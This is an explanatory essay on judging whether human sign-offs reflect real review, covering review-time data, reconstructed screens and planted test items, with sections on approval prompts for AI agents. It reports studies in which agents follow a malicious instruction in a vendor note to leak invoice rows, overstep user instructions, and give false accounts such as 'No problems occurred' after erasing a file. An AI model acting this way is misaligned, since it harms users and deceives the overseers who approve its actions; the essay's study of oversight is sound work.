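As Courthouse News pointed out, a ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't decide who is right. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, including to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

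By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run from October 29, 2026, to mid-March 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027, so the 1.2 seconds is still a reported figure that Cigna disputes. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

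### Quick and genuine, slow and empty

Some reviewers approve in batches for good reasons. Suppose a faulty price feed sets off 40 alerts in one morning. An analyst spends 25 minutes on the first, confirms that the other 39 have the same cause, and closes them all with one click. The log may show one long review and 39 that took no time. An assessor can treat decisions made within a few seconds of each other as one action, time that action, and check a few of the alerts to see whether they had the same cause.

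Utah officers often submit nearly identical affidavits for several suspects in one case, which could have explained the fast approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested this by dropping every affidavit that closely matched any other. The median approval time fell by about twelve seconds, to 2 minutes 38 seconds, so judges were just as quick with affidavits that had no near-copy.

More experienced judges in Utah also approved warrants faster, by about 13 seconds for each extra year on the bench. The researchers say either skill or boredom could explain this. Judges who had once been criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than the others, although they had presumably spent part of their careers looking for flaws in warrants. The researchers don't draw causal conclusions from these figures, but the figures are still a good reason not to rank reviewers by speed and discipline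 the fastest.

Reviewers sometimes work outside the system that records their decisions. An analyst may read the alerts in an exported spreadsheet, or discuss one with a colleague by phone, and open the case system only to enter the result. If so, there should be a spreadsheet or a call record. Assessors who have no display times and use the gaps between decisions instead face the same problem. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite press reports about the judge who approved the warrant for Breonna Taylor's apartment in Louisville, where police shot and killed Taylor in 2020. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes, an average of three minutes between signatures. That pace would be damning if the judge read each warrant just before signing it, but less so if she had read all five beforehand.

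A window left open makes a review look longer than it was. The longest review in the Utah data lasted 181,774 minutes, or about 126 days, and ended in a denial. The judge clearly didn't spend four months on it. Less extreme cases are harder to spot, but an assessor can look for them by adding up a reviewer's logged times for a day. If 60 alerts add up to fourteen hours in an eight-hour shift, the analyst had several windows open at once, and the long times in her log are very weak evidence of how long she spent on each alert.

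Reviewers who know they are being timed can let the time pass without reviewing. De Figueiredo and colleagues warn that a compulsory timer would make police officers wait longer for a decision but might not change how long judges spend reviewing. An approval prompt that keeps the "allow" button grey for thirty seconds has the same problem. Every review then lasts at least thirty seconds, so the recorded time no longer shows whether a reviewer read the request or only waited. A cluster of decisions at 31 and 32 seconds would suggest that reviewers were only waiting.

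A firm that wants its review times to stay informative should therefore collect them without setting a target, and keep the data from before staff learned they were being timed. It should also avoid rewarding speed. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

### Patterns across many decisions

A single short review time can have an innocent explanation, so an assessor learns more from looking at a few hundred decisions at once. She should begin with the share of reviews below the minimum rather than the average. Two analysts might both average two minutes, for example, but one takes between one and three minutes over every alert, while the other closes four out of five in five seconds and spends nearly ten minutes on each of the rest. The second analyst may be sorting the alerts sensibly, or she may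 be clearing most of them unread. To find out, the assessor can check whether the alerts that got ten minutes were the difficult ones.

People who read what they approve generally take longer over longer documents. In Utah, the correlation between an affidavit's length and its approval time was only 0.069, which the researchers call effectively zero. It was no higher when they counted only the facts toward the affidavit's length.

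The result may exaggerate the problem. Even after the researchers removed the most extreme records, the data included an approval that had supposedly taken 43 hours, and a few such records can hide a real relationship between length and review time among the thousands of ordinary ones. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the district, the date and the judge's background, each extra 600 words added about a minute. That would be consistent with a judge scanning the extra text. An assessor can avoid the distortion by sorting the items into short, medium and long ones and comparing the median time for each group. If agent-written code changes of 50 lines and 1,000 lines both have a median review time of 40 seconds, the reviewers are not reading the long ones.

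Approvals and refusals are also worth timing separately. Utah's judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny an application, well over twice as long as to approve one. Denials could in theory be faster, since a judge can stop reading at the first fatal gap but has to check everything before approving. The researchers infer that judges open an affidavit expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Part of the difference is probably clerical, because judges have to write a reason for each denial. A gap like this doesn't prove that the approvals were given without real review, but it does mean that an assessor shouldn't defend them using the average time for all decisions.

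Comparing reviewers who share a queue removes some of the uncertainty about how hard the items were. Within one Utah district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, although judges there took turns on call and should have received a broadly similar mix over time. A few judges had a median review time of about a minute. The comparison can't establish which judges had the right pace, and a slow judge may just be a slow reader. But if two analysts draw alerts at random from the same queue, and one takes 20 seconds and the other three minutes, the assessor can re-examine 50 closed alerts from each. If the fast analyst missed no more than the slow one, she was probably faster because she was more skilled.

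The time of day can affect a review as much as who does it. An analyst may take a median of 90 seconds per alert in the morning and eight seconds after four o'clock. Her training, authority and software are the same all day, so unless the easy alerts happen to arrive late, she was most likely trying to empty the queue before going home. Her late-afternoon closures are the ones to reopen first.

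## Reconstructing what the reviewer was shown

A careful reviewer can study a screen for ten minutes and still approve something disastrous because a crucial fact wasn't on it. The record will show a long review time, and her comment may be accurate. To judge the sign-off, an assessor has to work out what the screen showed when the reviewer decided and compare it with what she needed to know.

The assessor can start from the list of essential facts she drew up to calculate minimum review times. For each fact, she finds out whether it was on screen when the reviewer opened the item, a scroll or a click away, held elsewhere in the firm, or not available to anyone.

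Few sign-off files include a copy of the screen, so she usually has to rebuild it from the software version the firm was running that day, the reviewer's access rights and the data as it stood then. Opening an old alert in today's system isn't enough, because the layout and the customer's details may have changed. If a screenshot from the period survives, perhaps in a training manual or an email to the help desk, she can test her method by rebuilding that screen and comparing the two.

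### Windsor Street Capital's daily lists

In September 2014 a couple in their eighties moved 19,868 shares in a bank, worth $197,289, to a brokerage later renamed Windsor Street Capital. The husband had inherited the original holding in 1978, and the couple had never sold a share. Within a week a broker sold the entire holding, and eight days later he bought back about the same number of shares. He and his successor repeated this almost every month until the following June and charged commission on nearly every trade.

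According to FINRA's *Hearing Panel Decision* (2018), the account had lost $94,908 by the time the firm closed it in December 2015. Its costs were $102,124, nearly all commissions. Without them, the account would have made a small gain.

Supervisors were supposed to catch this kind of trading by reviewing a daily list of trades. Each line gave the account number, the share, whether the customer had bought or sold, the quantity, the total amount and the commission. The list left out the account's earlier trades, its accumulated losses and charges, its balance and the customer's investment profile.

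Windsor Street limited its combined charge to 5 per cent when a customer sold one security and used the money to buy another at about the same time. The broker charged 3.26 per cent on the sale on October 16 and 3.63 per cent on the repurchase on October 28, for a total of 6.89 per cent. Because each charge was below the limit, a supervisor would have had to connect entries on two lists twelve days apart to notice the excess. The firm also changed the broker's supervisor on October 16, so whoever reviewed the October repurchase had probably not reviewed the September trades.

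The missing facts were in separate monthly reports on active accounts, which Windsor Street received from the clearing firms that processed its trades. Each report gave a twelve-month history of trading, commissions and losses. The clearing firms flagged this account in eight of its first ten months. The report for January 2015 showed that the couple had paid $46,312 in commissions on eight trades in five months, while the account lost 16 per cent of its value.

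Windsor Street didn't require anyone to record that they had reviewed these reports. The chief compliance officer said he had discussed them with the sales managers, but he kept no record of those discussions. Nobody had signed off on the pattern of trades, so a supervisor's sign-off on the daily list would have been evidence only about single trades. Adding a column to the list for the account's commissions to date would have put $46,312 next to the $5,382 charged on January 26.

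The panel didn't accept the list's poor design as an excuse, because the list still showed two red flags. The couple's trades were worth $150,000 to $200,000 when most others were below $30,000, and they recurred month after month. A typical day's list had only about ten trades, so these trades would have stood out. If a screen left out an essential fact, an assessor should therefore also ask whether the facts it did show should have made the reviewer look further.

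The panel fined the firm $500,000. After the firm gave up its hearing, the panel decided the case by weighing the evidence in the written record, but the firm's lawyer had withdrawn and the firm offered no exhibits of its own.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order software had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field and created a basket worth $444 billion, with orders in 349 stocks.

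The trader then checked the size of the basket in a single field. This field should have multiplied the units by the index price of $7,684.40, but the price feed was down and the software used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Several other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the settlement with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large British financial firms.

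A pop-up box with 711 warnings then appeared. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, the box showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll to read them all, 40 screenfuls in total. The trader could click either of two buttons, "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft, and the trader overrode them all with one click.

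The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, but scrolling down to it would not have revealed the total. Because of the broken price feed, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Most of the other warnings were about single orders that exceeded $50 million or 30 per cent of a stock's usual daily volume. The average order in a $58 million basket of 349 stocks is about $166,000, so if the first 18 lines were warnings of this kind, any one of them should have looked absurd.

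The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second box, which was for final confirmation and showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, some 3,400 times what the trader intended.

An assessor should judge these two clicks separately. When the trader overrode the warnings, the box didn't show the total, and the field the trader had relied on was wrong. But the right figure was on the screen when the trader confirmed the order, so a lack of information can't explain that click. Habit may explain it, since people learn to click through familiar prompts.

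The software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million and settled with both regulators for about £61.6 million in total. The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed". Citigroup afterwards added a hard block on any basket above $4 billion, which would have stopped the order regardless of what the trader had read. Its New York desk had used this type of limit since 2013.

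A reconstruction of the trader's screen also has to reproduce the broken price feed. If an assessor entered the same order today with the feed working, the value field would show about $444 billion, and the trader would look reckless for ignoring a figure that was missing at the time.

### Approval prompts that show a command without its effects

An approval prompt for an AI agent usually describes the agent's next action, but the reviewer needs to know what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products, many of them coding assistants, and finds that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. The prompts vary widely.

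| What the prompt shows | Examples in the survey | What the reviewer may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question, such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | Almost anything about the action |
| The raw command | Claude Code | What the command will change |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI, Microsoft Agent Framework | Whether the explanation is complete |
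| The changes to a file, line by line | Claude Code for file edits, Devin | What happens when the changed file runs |
| A plan | Devin | The individual steps |
| A summary with details that expand | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | Whatever she leaves closed |

Wang and colleagues worked from public documents as of April 2026. Companies change these prompts often, so an assessor should check the version the firm was using. The fuller displays appear mostly with file edits and plans. The everyday prompt to approve a single command usually shows just the command on one line.

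*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. (YOLO, short for "you only live once", is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers identified uninformative approval prompts as a cause in 31 of the 290 reports. These prompts showed commands but not their effects on files.

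In one report, the prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py". Programmers run commands like this all the time, but it executes whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt included none of that code. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission for a long chain of instructions that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the change and searched for the result, but their only effect was to replace the word. Someone who saw both prompts could reasonably have worried more about the second, even though it was harmless.

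These reports can't show how common uninformative prompts are, because people tend to publish the cases that go wrong. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so an assessor would have no prompt to reconstruct.

When an agent changes files, software can show the reviewer the effects themselves. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and lists them for the user before making them permanent. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command also deleted or overwrote files it shouldn't have touched. In eight tasks, the agent saw the list of changes and undid the damage itself. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, including the deletion of a source folder, but the user could still have rejected it. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many would have rejected the damage.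 The method also can't undo the disclosure of a password to an agent, so the system asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

### An experiment with four approval screens

Some actions are harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent follows a malicious instruction in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

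The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
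| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens contained the same facts. The log listed events in the order they happened. The consequence screen showed their combined effect just above the buttons: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether that broke the instructions.

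The benefit of this arrangement is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true difference under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The interval for comprehension also includes zero. Only the interval for time saved, estimated at about five seconds, excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

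The case for adding the facts in the first place is stronger. Volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when shown the short description and 39 of 120 when shown the full log. They knew their task was to approve or refuse, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. An analyst who rarely sees an unsafe request may well do worse. Approvals based on one-line descriptions are therefore weak evidence of supervision, even if the reviewers read every description.

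In the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller screens, the log and the consequence screen.

### Building a display record

An assessor wouldn't have to rebuild the screen if the firm had kept a display record, which is a stored copy or verifiable fingerprint of exactly what the reviewer was shown. Software can create one in four steps.

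A system can build the approval prompt from the action the agent actually requested, including the real account numbers, file names and recipients. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design in which a separate program, outside the agent's reach, converts each request into a standard description and shows that description to the reviewer.

The software then stores what it displayed. It can keep the full text or a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The full text is more useful, because a fingerprint can only confirm that a copy produced later is genuine. The full text also takes little space. The Tuesday alert had 540 words, or 3 to 4 kilobytes, so a month of 2,000 similar alerts would need less than 10 megabytes. But the text is full of customer data, so privacy is a reason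 to limit copies. A firm could keep the text in the case file and the fingerprint in a log that the reviewing department can't change. The record should also include the software version, the size of the window and any data that was missing.

The third step is to link what the reviewer saw to what the software did. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves a snapshot of the complete request, including the tool and its settings, and suspends that piece of work. If the reviewer approves, the software runs the saved request, so the agent can't get approval for one action and then carry out another. An assessor can later check that the request on the screen has the same fingerprint as the one the software ran. Kodathala and colleagues point out that European payment rules use a similar idea. The code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount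 and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running AI agents and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight of the systems, and in four of those the action could change after the reviewer approved it.

Matching requests may still have different effects. Suppose a reviewer reads the code in setup.py and approves running it, but somebody edits the file before the agent runs it. The command is unchanged, but the agent runs code the reviewer didn't see. For an action like this, the record needs a fingerprint of the file as well as the command.

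Finally, the software logs what the reviewer scrolled to, expanded or opened. At Citigroup, such a log would have recorded that only 18 of the 711 warnings ever appeared on the screen. For the Tuesday alert, the finished record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | 180-word summary, 60 orders, links to the account-opening form and the related-account search |
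| In view on opening | The summary and the first 20 orders |
| Scrolled to or opened | The other 40 orders, the account-opening form |
| Never opened | The related-account search |
| Action on the screen | Close the alert |
| Action carried out | Close the alert, with a matching fingerprint |

If the analyst wrote that she checked for related accounts, the assessor now has a specific reason to doubt it, unless another system's access log shows that she looked them up.

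### Summaries written by the agent under review

Suppose the analyst did open the related-account search and found one sentence from the agent, "I searched for related accounts and found none." The agent had searched only under the customer's surname, so it missed the account that was selling while he bought, which belonged to a company he owned.

The display record would be complete and genuine, and it would show that the sentence was on her screen. But it would be poor evidence that anyone had checked for related accounts, because the only source for that claim is the agent whose work she was supposed to review. Branch manager Sandra Logay relied on the same kind of evidence when she believed a broker's claim that the complaints about him were baseless.

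The search software could have supplied the entry directly: "Searched by surname, 0 results. Not searched: company ownership, shared bank details." The analyst could then have seen the gap and asked for another search. If she had approved anyway, the assessor would know she had the information she needed to refuse.

Agents can give a wrong account of their work because they don't know what they have done. Zhong and colleagues studied reports of agents causing harm. Among the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. One agent stated "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. These percentages come from cases that had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how reliable agents' summaries are in general.

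Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models in place of human approvers to test how much the source of the displayed text matters. The models caught 30 per cent of harmful requests when the display was based on the agent's description, and 98 per cent when it was based on the actual request. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Human reviewers might gain less from the better display, especially late in a long queue.

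Agents' summaries can help a reviewer find her way around a long file, so a firm doesn't have to ban them, but it should label them and keep them apart from facts that come directly from its own systems. Those systems also make mistakes. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built to supply facts for their consequence screen detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. It missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. An "unknown" like that is useful to a reviewer. Citigroup's software, by contrast, had no price for the index but displayed a plausible number anyway.

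### Facts on the screen that the reviewer missed

A display record shows what information was available to the reviewer, but not what she understood. The volunteers who used the full log had every relevant fact on their screens and still approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests. Display records of those 39 decisions would show that nothing was missing. So would a record of the Citigroup trader's last click, because the box displayed the correct total of $196 billion.

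Cryptography doesn't remove this limit. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the reviewer's phone signs the fingerprint of the request, so an outsider can verify that the approval came from her phone and covers that exact request. But the outsider still has to trust that the page displayed the request correctly on her screen.

Like an access log, a display record is therefore more useful for rejecting a sign-off than for confirming one. If the reviewer didn't already know an essential fact, and it was neither on the screen nor in anything she opened, her approval was uninformed, however long she spent on it. Even if the fact was shown, the assessor still needs evidence that she took it in. For the Tuesday alert, a question from the analyst about the size of the 43rd order would be much better evidence than a log entry showing that she had scrolled past it.

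## Testing whether the reviewer would have refused

Even when the screen showed every essential fact, an assessor still has to find out whether the reviewer would have refused a bad item. The easiest figure to get is the approval rate, the share of items the reviewer approves. The best-known one for AI agents comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93 per cent of permission prompts.

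Anthropic concludes that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its remedy, auto mode, hands most of these decisions to a classifier, a separate AI model that blocks actions it judges dangerous. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a substitute for careful review of important systems, and it calls switching to it "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

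An approval rate means little without some idea of how many requests were bad, so the rate alone doesn't support either of two recent claims about human approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97 per cent and argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had already called human approval a formality, based on an approval rate of 93 per cent.

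### What an approval rate can show

Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's requests are bad. An attentive reviewer refuses 80 per cent of those, and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the good ones. Her refusal rate is

(0.01 × 0.80) + (0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0179

so she approves about 98.2 per cent of everything. That is a higher rate than Claude Code's users have, yet she catches four bad requests in five. Somebody who refused three prompts in every hundred at random would match the users' 97 per cent while letting through 97 per cent of the dangerous requests.

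Her approval rate also changes with the queue, even if her skill does not:

| Bad requests in the queue | Her approval rate | Chance of no refusals in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 34% |
| 1% | 98.2% | 16% |
| 10% | 91.1% | 0.01% |

If 1 per cent of requests are bad, she would go 300 decisions without a refusal only about 0.4 per cent of the time. A run of 300 approvals therefore looks suspicious, but partly because she sometimes refuses good requests, which make up more than half of her refusals. A reviewer who caught just as many bad requests but never refused a good one would go 300 decisions without a refusal about 9 per cent of the time.

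The rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Users can also stop an agent without refusing a prompt. Resilient Cyber, summarising another Anthropic study, reports that experienced users approved everything automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. An assessor who counted only refused prompts would miss those interruptions.

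Approval rates for different kinds of request shouldn't be combined either. Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent of requests for a single permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. They probably reject many of those plans because they want changes, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, users evidently read some approval screens and reject what they are shown.

### Planted test items

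A firm can test whether a reviewer catches bad items, without guessing how many are already in the queue, by adding known bad items called planted test items. The attentive reviewer misses each one 20 per cent of the time, so she misses three out of three only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Someone who approves everything unread always misses all three.

To get equally strong evidence from ordinary decisions, an assessor would need about 270 approvals in a row, or about 600 if the reviewer never refuses good requests. She would also need to know the share of bad requests, which doesn't affect the planted test.

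Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If a reviewer's true miss rate is *m*, her chance of catching all *n* planted items is (1 − *m*)^*n*. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest plausible miss rate is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For more than a handful of items, that rate is about 3/*n*.

| Planted items, all caught | Her true miss rate could still be as high as | Estimate from 3/*n* |
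|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |

Each of the brokerage's two analysts handled about 870 alerts in March, or more than 10,000 a year at that pace. Adding 30 planted alerts a year would increase each analyst's workload by 0.3 per cent, or about ten hours at twenty minutes per alert.

If a planted alert depends on a related account that the analyst's screen doesn't show, the test is unfair, and her approval reflects the screen's omission more than her own judgment. The firm should write down in advance which facts ought to make her refuse and confirm that she can see them.

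### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Anthropic ran a test of this kind through a research vendor. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

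This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97 per cent. It may still exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which an attentive reviewer would miss one time in five, so the result describes the group and is not a fair measure of any individual tester.

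People also miss many bad actions when those actions are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action individually allowed 40 per cent of these (96 of 238).

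Some of those approvals are debatable. Nearly nine in ten participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that action, participants still approved about a third of the rest. Their approval rate across all 18 actions was about 73 per cent, far below that of Claude Code's users, so a low rate doesn't guarantee good review either.

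In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python skills. In some tasks, a coding agent produced code that passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Success rates ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a firm needs to plant items of differing difficulty before it can say much about a reviewer.

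In 34 of the 43 failed cases, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yan's participants likewise reported feeling in control under every permission system tested. So a reviewer's sincere statement that she was satisfied is weak evidence that she would have caught a problem.

Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Part of the gap is probably time spent making the repair. But those who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62 per cent compared with 43, which fits with stopping to read and think. A review log that subtracted this time as idle would have removed much of the gap.

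### Rare items and airport scanners

In all these experiments except Anthropic's, people saw bad items far more often than an analyst would. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in at most 10 per cent of trials. They also answer "nothing there" sooner and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

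Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review experiments that made people wait before answering or used eye trackers to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Neither method removed the low-prevalence effect. This is another reason to doubt that keeping an approval prompt's "allow" button grey for thirty seconds makes people review more carefully.

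Planted items with feedback did help in one of Becker and colleagues' own experiments. In it, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, with a T in 10 per cent of the ordinary trials. They found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback on whether a T had been there. False alarms stayed rare, although they had increased in an earlier experiment with a similar method.

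In a second experiment with two targets, T and O, participants improved most on whichever target appeared more often in the planted trials. So if a brokerage plants only alerts about related accounts, its analysts may get better at finding those but not at spotting spoofing. Their score on the planted alerts would overstate how well they review other alerts.

The experiments also planted targets at a far higher rate than most firms could. The 50 extra trials raised the share containing a target to as much as 25 per cent, while 30 planted alerts among 10,000 would hardly change what an analyst expects to see. A firm can therefore use sparse planting to measure review but should not count on it to improve review. Finding a T is also much simpler than judging a customer's trades, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

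Airports plant test items on a large scale, using software called threat image projection. It inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags, then displays a message that the threat was a test. Screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the inserted threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum score has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

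These scores go into the record of how well each person reviews, which is more than most brokerages have for their analysts. But the record has to be complete. In 2016 GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that airports had not sent all their results to the national database as required, partly because of incompatible software. A firm that loses test results in this way could end up with data only from the teams whose software worked.

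### Recognisable tests and escaped explosives

Reviewers can score well by learning to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images, and estimated that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. One image showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with a threat in a bag.

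Analysts could recognize a planted alert by a customer number outside the usual range or an account with only a few days of history. To avoid this, the firm can copy the structure of real past cases and change the names and amounts. It can then ask a few experienced analysts who won't be tested to pick the planted alerts out of a mixed pile. If they do much better than chance, the test isn't ready.

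A planted item can also do harm if nobody stops it. In January 2010, Slovak border police hid plastic explosives in the luggage of a man flying to Dublin, to test sniffer dogs at Poprad-Tatry airport. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, the Slovak interior ministry said a dog found the explosives, but the handler removed only one of two batches before he was called to another job, and forgot the second. But Newsday reported that the police had used nine passengers' bags and that about 90 grams of explosive in one of them went undetected. In both accounts, the explosive reached Dublin, and the passenger did not know about it until Irish police raided his home.

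With software, a firm can make the test harmless from the start. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. A brokerage can use a fictional customer, but it needs someone to intercept an escalated alert before the firm files a suspicious activity report on that customer. It should keep the list of planted alerts where the reviewing department can't see it, and subtract the planted alerts when it reconciles alerts raised with alerts closed.

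Secret tests can also make staff distrust their managers. Analysts who first hear of them in a disciplinary meeting may start escalating everything to protect themselves. Telling analysts that planted items exist, without saying when they will appear, avoids most of these problems. It may also make them more careful, so the firm should keep the tests running as long as it relies on the results.

A firm also should not punish someone for a single run of misses. If 20 attentive analysts each get three planted items, there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one will miss all three. A sensible response to three misses is to plant more items for that analyst and re-examine some of her closed alerts.

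### Growing less careful over time

Reviewers who do well in their first month may not do well a year later. Even within a single session, the testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because testers who click through quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that a visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it justifies little more than further research.

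Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same change in ordinary work. They followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects was flat or falling.

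Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval is the best explanation, but admit that they couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, approving more of it would be reasonable. The fall in comments doesn't show which explanation is right, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to complain about. Planted items of constant difficulty would help, because a reviewer whose approvals rise while she keeps catching the planted items is probably responding to better code.

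Practitioners report both approving requests out of habit and reviewing them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission prompts. Of those 107, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". But 47.7 per cent of those surveyed on prompts said they read requests carefully, and 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

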